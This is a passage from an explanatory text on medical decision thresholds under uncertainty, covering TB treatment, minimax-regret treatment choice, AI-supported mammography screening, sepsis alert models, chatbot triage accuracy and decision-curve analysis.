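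The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers inferred the thresholds of clinicians in South Africa from their decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis (TB). For TB meningitis, an infection around the brain, the threshold was about 51% for stable patients and close to zero for unstable ones. For possible TB elsewhere in the body, it was about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones.

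Doctors' intuitive thresholds for treatment can be far from the calculated ones. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals put the threshold for treating TB at 52.5% on average, but the threshold calculated from their own estimates of benefit and harm was 2.8%. Adding financial cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to only 11.9%. Among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25% and the calculated ones were between 2.0% and 5.9%.

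One explanation is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating a healthy patient more than the harm they allow by not treating a sick one. Withholding treatment then feels cautious even when it has the higher expected loss. But de Rooij and colleagues add that the expected-loss calculation can omit other things clinicians care about, such as the strain on an overloaded clinic. An engineer who copies doctors' past decisions will also copy their thresholds, and so needs to know which of these reasons explains those thresholds.

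Patients' values can move the threshold too. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider people who have had a blood clot and may have another. An anticoagulant is worthwhile if the risk of a new clot without it is above

(weight of a bleed relative to a clot) × (risk of a bleed from the drug) / (share of clots that the drug prevents).

Suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. The threshold for treatment is then a 2.5% risk of a new clot for a patient who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad, and a 5% risk for one who thinks a bleed is twice as bad. Software that recommends the drug at one fixed cutoff does not account for this difference between patients.

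### When testing is the cautious choice

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for cases where a test is available. Below the first, the disease is so improbable that a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the second, it is so probable that a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it. The doctor should test only between the two. If the test detects a share Se of sick patients and correctly clears a share Sp of healthy ones, the thresholds are

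- test instead of leaving alone: (1 − Sp) × H / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]
- treat without testing: Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B].

De Rooij and colleagues report that rapid genetic tests for TB detect 73% to 91% of the cases that a laboratory culture would find, and clear 96% to 98% of patients without TB. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases and clears 97% of patients without TB, and the benefit of treating someone who has TB is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should then neither test nor treat if the probability of TB is below 0.4%, test if it is between 0.4% and 35%, and treat without testing if it is above 35%.

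A test can also keep disagreement about the probability of disease from affecting the decision. Suppose a model's evidence is consistent with any probability from 5% to 30%. Without a test, the 10% treatment threshold falls inside that range, so the choice depends on the decision rule. If the test is available, testing is best at any probability between 0.4% and 35%, which covers the whole range.

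These formulas leave out any harm, cost or delay from the test itself. TB culture results often arrive after the doctor has had to decide whether to treat. For an unstable patient with possible meningitis, waiting for a result can be the most dangerous option.

### When the data only bound a treatment's effect

Calculating the threshold requires an estimate of the treatment's benefit, which may be as uncertain as the diagnosis. Manski starts from what the records show and adds assumptions only if they are credible. Suppose a hospital gave all its patients standard care for many years, and that care succeeded in 50% of them. Its doctors have since given a new treatment to 40% of patients, and it succeeded in 75% of those.

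Nobody knows how it would have worked in the other 60%. At worst it would have failed in all of them, and at best it would have succeeded in all. Its success rate over the whole population therefore lies between

0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 0% = 30% and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 100% = 90%.

More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of patients who didn't get the treatment. A model trained on the records could give a point estimate of 75%, but only under the assumption that the treated patients were like the rest. That assumption is false if doctors chose the healthiest patients for the new treatment.

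Credible assumptions can narrow the range. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' records give survival rate ranges of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the three clinicians treat similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. If one of them sees sicker patients, this conclusion may be wrong.

Without such an assumption, the hospital has to choose between a success rate known to be 50% and one that could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The table shows the share of patients treated successfully, with regret in percentage points in brackets.

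| Policy | New treatment succeeds in 30% | New treatment succeeds in 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care for all | 50% (0) | 50% (40) |
| New treatment for all | 30% (20) | 90% (0) |
| New treatment for two thirds | 36.7% (13.3) | 76.7% (13.3) |

Under maximin, the hospital keeps standard care, because its worst result, 50%, is better than the new treatment's worst result. Under minimax regret, the hospital chooses the new treatment if all patients must receive the same one, because the largest regret is then 20 points instead of 40. If it can split its patients, it gives the new treatment to 40/(40 + 20), or two thirds, of them, which lowers the largest regret to 13.3 points.

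Manski also criticises the usual way of reading a clinical trial, which favours standard care for a different reason. Doctors keep the old treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the old and new treatments work equally well. By convention, the test has a 5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real improvement of a given size. The theory of testing doesn't justify this imbalance for patients, and the test doesn't account for how much each error would harm them, as minimax regret does.

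### Learning from a split, and its ethics

The three policies also differ in how much the hospital learns from them. Under maximin nobody receives the new treatment, so the range is still 30% to 90% ten years later. Suppose instead that the hospital sees 300 patients in a month and gives the new treatment to 200 of them, chosen at random, and that it succeeds in 120. The estimated success rate is then 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The whole range is now above 50%, so every rule would give the next patients the new treatment.

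The hospital would learn slightly more about the new treatment by giving it to all 300 patients, but if the treatment succeeds in only 30%, the hospital would lose 60 successes instead of 40. It would also have no patients on standard care that month for comparison, and the 50% success rate for standard care may be out of date. A trial with 50 patients on the new treatment would risk only 10 successes. The two-thirds rule balances the possible errors for current patients but ignores how the results could help later ones, so it may not give the best size for an experiment.

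The way regret is measured affects how readily the minimax regret rule splits patients between treatments. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) applies the rule to sample data and squares regret so that large shortfalls count more. The best policy then always splits patients, however narrow the range of possible effects, and the share on each treatment changes gradually with the evidence.

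Splitting means giving different care to patients whom nobody can tell apart. A random draw gives each patient the same chance of getting the better care, but one group will probably do worse. A planner responsible for all 300 patients can defend splitting as protection against a large mistake, but it is harder to defend for a doctor who is responsible for one patient and thinks one treatment is better for that patient.

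Research ethics normally requires both real uncertainty among experts and the patient's consent. A range from well below standard care to well above it is good evidence of uncertainty, but it doesn't replace consent. If a hospital's software assigned treatments at random without telling anyone, the hospital would be experimenting on its patients. The hospital could let patients choose instead, but those who chose the new treatment might be healthier than the others, which would bring back the original problem with the records.

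### Breast screening with one reader or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The second reading is a precaution that takes up scarce radiologist time. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to need it. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

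The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading in 2021 and 2022, and followed them for two years. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings because the last screening missed them or they were not yet visible. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with counts from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

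| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that the procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance, although news reports presented it as a reduction. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. For a health service that plans for the worst plausible case, this result is more useful than the 12% estimate. That worst case is about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women,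 with far less reading.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't always help patients. Some cancers would never have troubled the patient, and detecting them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery or other treatment. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 could be cancers found more than two years before they would have caused symptoms, cancers that would never have caused any, or a chance difference between the groups. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the share found at screening, so the rise in that share from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show which explanation is right.

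*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though they present these counts only as descriptions. Later screening rounds will provide more evidence, because if AI found cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer in the AI group.

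A hospital that adopts the procedure also has to recheck the cutoff when the software changes. In a Norwegian study of past mammograms, the newer version of an AI model gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version gave it to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. At a cutoff of 10, more than half of these missed cancers would again have had only one reader.

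### Learning when to defer to a clinician

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, whereas CoDoC, developed by researchers at Google, lets an AI system decide some cases alone. Dvijotham and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC is a second program added to an existing diagnostic model. It learns from the model's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the confirmed diagnoses in past cases, and it doesn't need the images.

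CoDoC uses these records to estimate at which scores the clinicians are more reliable than the model. Suppose that among scans scored between 0.4 and 0.5, the model was wrong in 20% of cases and the clinicians in 8%. CoDoC would send new scans with such scores to a clinician. If the model was wrong in 1% of scans scored below 0.1 and the clinicians in 2%, CoDoC would accept the model's answer for new scans scored below 0.1. Unlike Chow's rule, described in the section on fallbacks, which assigns a fixed loss to deferral, CoDoC accounts for how often clinicians err on the same kind of case.

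On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for TB, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems, without missing more cases.

These results come from replaying old decisions, so they depend on clinicians judging the deferred scans as they did before. Radiologists who see only difficult scans might become more suspicious, or tire sooner. The learned rule could also become outdated if the AI model, the clinicians or the mix of patients changed.

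### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's record. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

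At a cutoff within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. An AUROC of 0.5 means a ranking is no better than chance. The model's was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Even the correct alerts often gave doctors no new information. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If reviewing an alert takes ten minutes, staff spent about 83 minutes for each case of sepsis flagged, but more than six hours for each of these 183 patients. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of the missed cases but would make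 alert fatigue worse.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model, changed the definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local data addresses differences between hospitals, but it doesn't ensure that alerts come early enough. Kamran and colleagues tested the original model again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they used only scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness, the model ranked patients no better than chance. It had apparently relied on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered.

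### Language models that advise on urgency

People also ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. The chatbot can under-triage (recommend less urgent care than the patient needs) or over-triage (recommend more urgent care than needed). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, overall accuracy was 89%, but half of the test cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

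*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports the two errors separately. The researchers gave each chatbot messages based on 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same cases and chatbots recur throughout the test.

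Across all levels, 763 of the 786 errors (97.1%) were over-triage. The chatbots gave the correct level in only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

The chatbots' stated confidence could not serve as a useful trigger for a fallback, because it was "high" in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Every message contained all the facts needed for the decision, but real users may leave some out unless the chatbot asks.

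A study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, appears to contradict these results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how researchers led by Ashwin Ramaswamy tested it on 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions, such as a relative playing down the symptoms. The service under-triaged 52% of emergencies and, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

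However, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers to just four cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They tested six other models on the basic versions of these cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, which required them to pick one of four letters and forbade questions. The rate was 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a letter.

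Every free-text answer scored as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the four-point scale ranked below emergency care. Many answers also told the patient to seek more urgent help if a further symptom or reading turned up. The measured under-triage rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers score such advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its failures were harmless.

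Models also differ in how often they underestimate urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers asked three models questions about breathing problems. The under-triage rate for high-risk cases was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 also over-triaged slightly more cases overall than ChatGPT-5.5 did (7.3% against 5.3%), so its higher under-triage rate did not come with fewer false alarms.

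Nurses also make triage errors. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two language models with a physician's judgement of 1,505 children. Nurses rated 81 of the 129 most urgent children as less urgent than the physician did. Grok 3 rated 36.3% of all the children as more urgent than the physician did. Replacing the nurses with Grok 3 would therefore have exchanged underestimates of urgency for overestimates.

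### What caution costs other patients

Over-triage, or sending people to hospital who don't need to go, can put other patients at risk, and a test that counts only the person asking doesn't measure that risk. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users have an emergency, and the chatbot sends 95% of those users to hospital along with 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would send about 10 people with an emergency and 99 without one. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, over-triage takes resources from sicker patients and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

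The treatment threshold can include the harm of delaying other patients. If a hospital visit causes the patient a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 100 in an emergency, the threshold is a 1% chance of an emergency. If the visit also delays others, causing them a total loss of 2, the threshold rises to 3%. Delays are longer when the department is full, so the best threshold varies with the time of day, as it does for cars that share a control room.

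Not everyone follows the advice, though. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites one study in which 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the tool's advice. In another, 53% of people a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospitals waste less time when people ignore overcautious advice, but people who learn to ignore a cautious tool may also ignore it when it is right.

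False alarms in breast screening can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and expensive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The false-positive rate in MASAI's AI group was 1.5%, or about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 women screened.

### Comparing thresholds with decision curves

These harms are hard to measure on one scale, and doctors disagree about them. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, shows whether the disagreement matters. It uses net benefit, defined in the section on calibration as the share of patients correctly treated minus t/(1 − t) times the share needlessly treated.

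Here t is the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's formula, t = H/(B + H), makes the weight t/(1 − t) equal to H/B, the harm of a needless treatment divided by the benefit of a correct one. At a threshold of 10%, the harm of nine needless treatments equals the benefit of one correct treatment.

An analyst calculates the net benefit of three strategies (acting on the model, treating everyone and treating no one) at every reasonable threshold t and plots the three curves. The model is useful only where its curve is the highest. For a model that gives probabilities, the cutoff normally moves with t, while an alert with one fixed cutoff has the same shares of true and false positives at every t.

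The counts from Wong and colleagues are enough to do this for Epic's alert, with a full sepsis examination as the "treatment". The figures below are per 1,000 hospital stays.

| Threshold for examining a patient | Examine everyone | Examine after an alert | Examine no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37.5 | 17.0 | 0 |
| 8% | −14.8 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 15% | −98.4 | −6.2 | 0 |

At a threshold of 8%, using the alert is as good as finding 8.1 patients with sepsis per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. At 3%, examining everyone is better, and at 15%, ignoring the alert is better. The curves cross at 5.4%, the frequency of sepsis among patients without an alert, and at 12.1%, the frequency among patients with one. The alert can improve the decision only if the threshold lies between these frequencies.

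Doctors at a hospital don't have to agree on an exact threshold to use this result. If their thresholds were all between 6% and 11%, the alert would help them all. But if their thresholds ranged from 2% to 50%, as the figures for TB do, many of them would do better with a simpler policy. A better model would be useful over a wider range of thresholds.

The analysis also has limits. It counts an alert as a success even if the doctor has already started antibiotics, and it leaves out alert fatigue unless the analyst adds it to the harm of a false alarm. The curves describe the patients in the data, so a hospital with fewer sepsis cases would need to redraw them. When the probabilities are poorly calibrated, Rothblum and Yona's adjusted cutoffs, described in the section on calibration, can reduce the damage.

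### Evidence on patient outcomes

Net benefit assumes that a correct alert helps the patient by a known amount, which only a study of patient outcomes can check. One such study evaluated COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that uses conformal prediction to withhold its answer when a patient's data look unfamiliar. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), Boussina and colleagues compared deaths before and after two emergency departments there began using the model. In-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of about 17%. The study was not randomised, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall.

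*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia in which 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, not a learned model, so the trial is better evidence for prompt screening than for AI.

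MASAI hasn't shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer, and finding out would take many more years of follow-up. CoDoC's evaluation measured only diagnoses. The chest X-ray experiment with prediction sets used utilities researchers had assigned, not patients' outcomes after treatment.

There is even less evidence on outcomes for chatbots. The systematic review of triage tools found no reports of serious harm caused by AI, but it found under-triage rates of 2% to 17%, and a study that doesn't follow patients home can't detect harm that happens there. Tests on invented cases don't show how many people stay at home because of a chatbot, or how long others wait behind those it sends to hospital. A health service could measure both by randomly assigning clinics different triage cutoffs and comparing deaths, admissions and waiting times for all their patients, including those who never used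 the chatbot.
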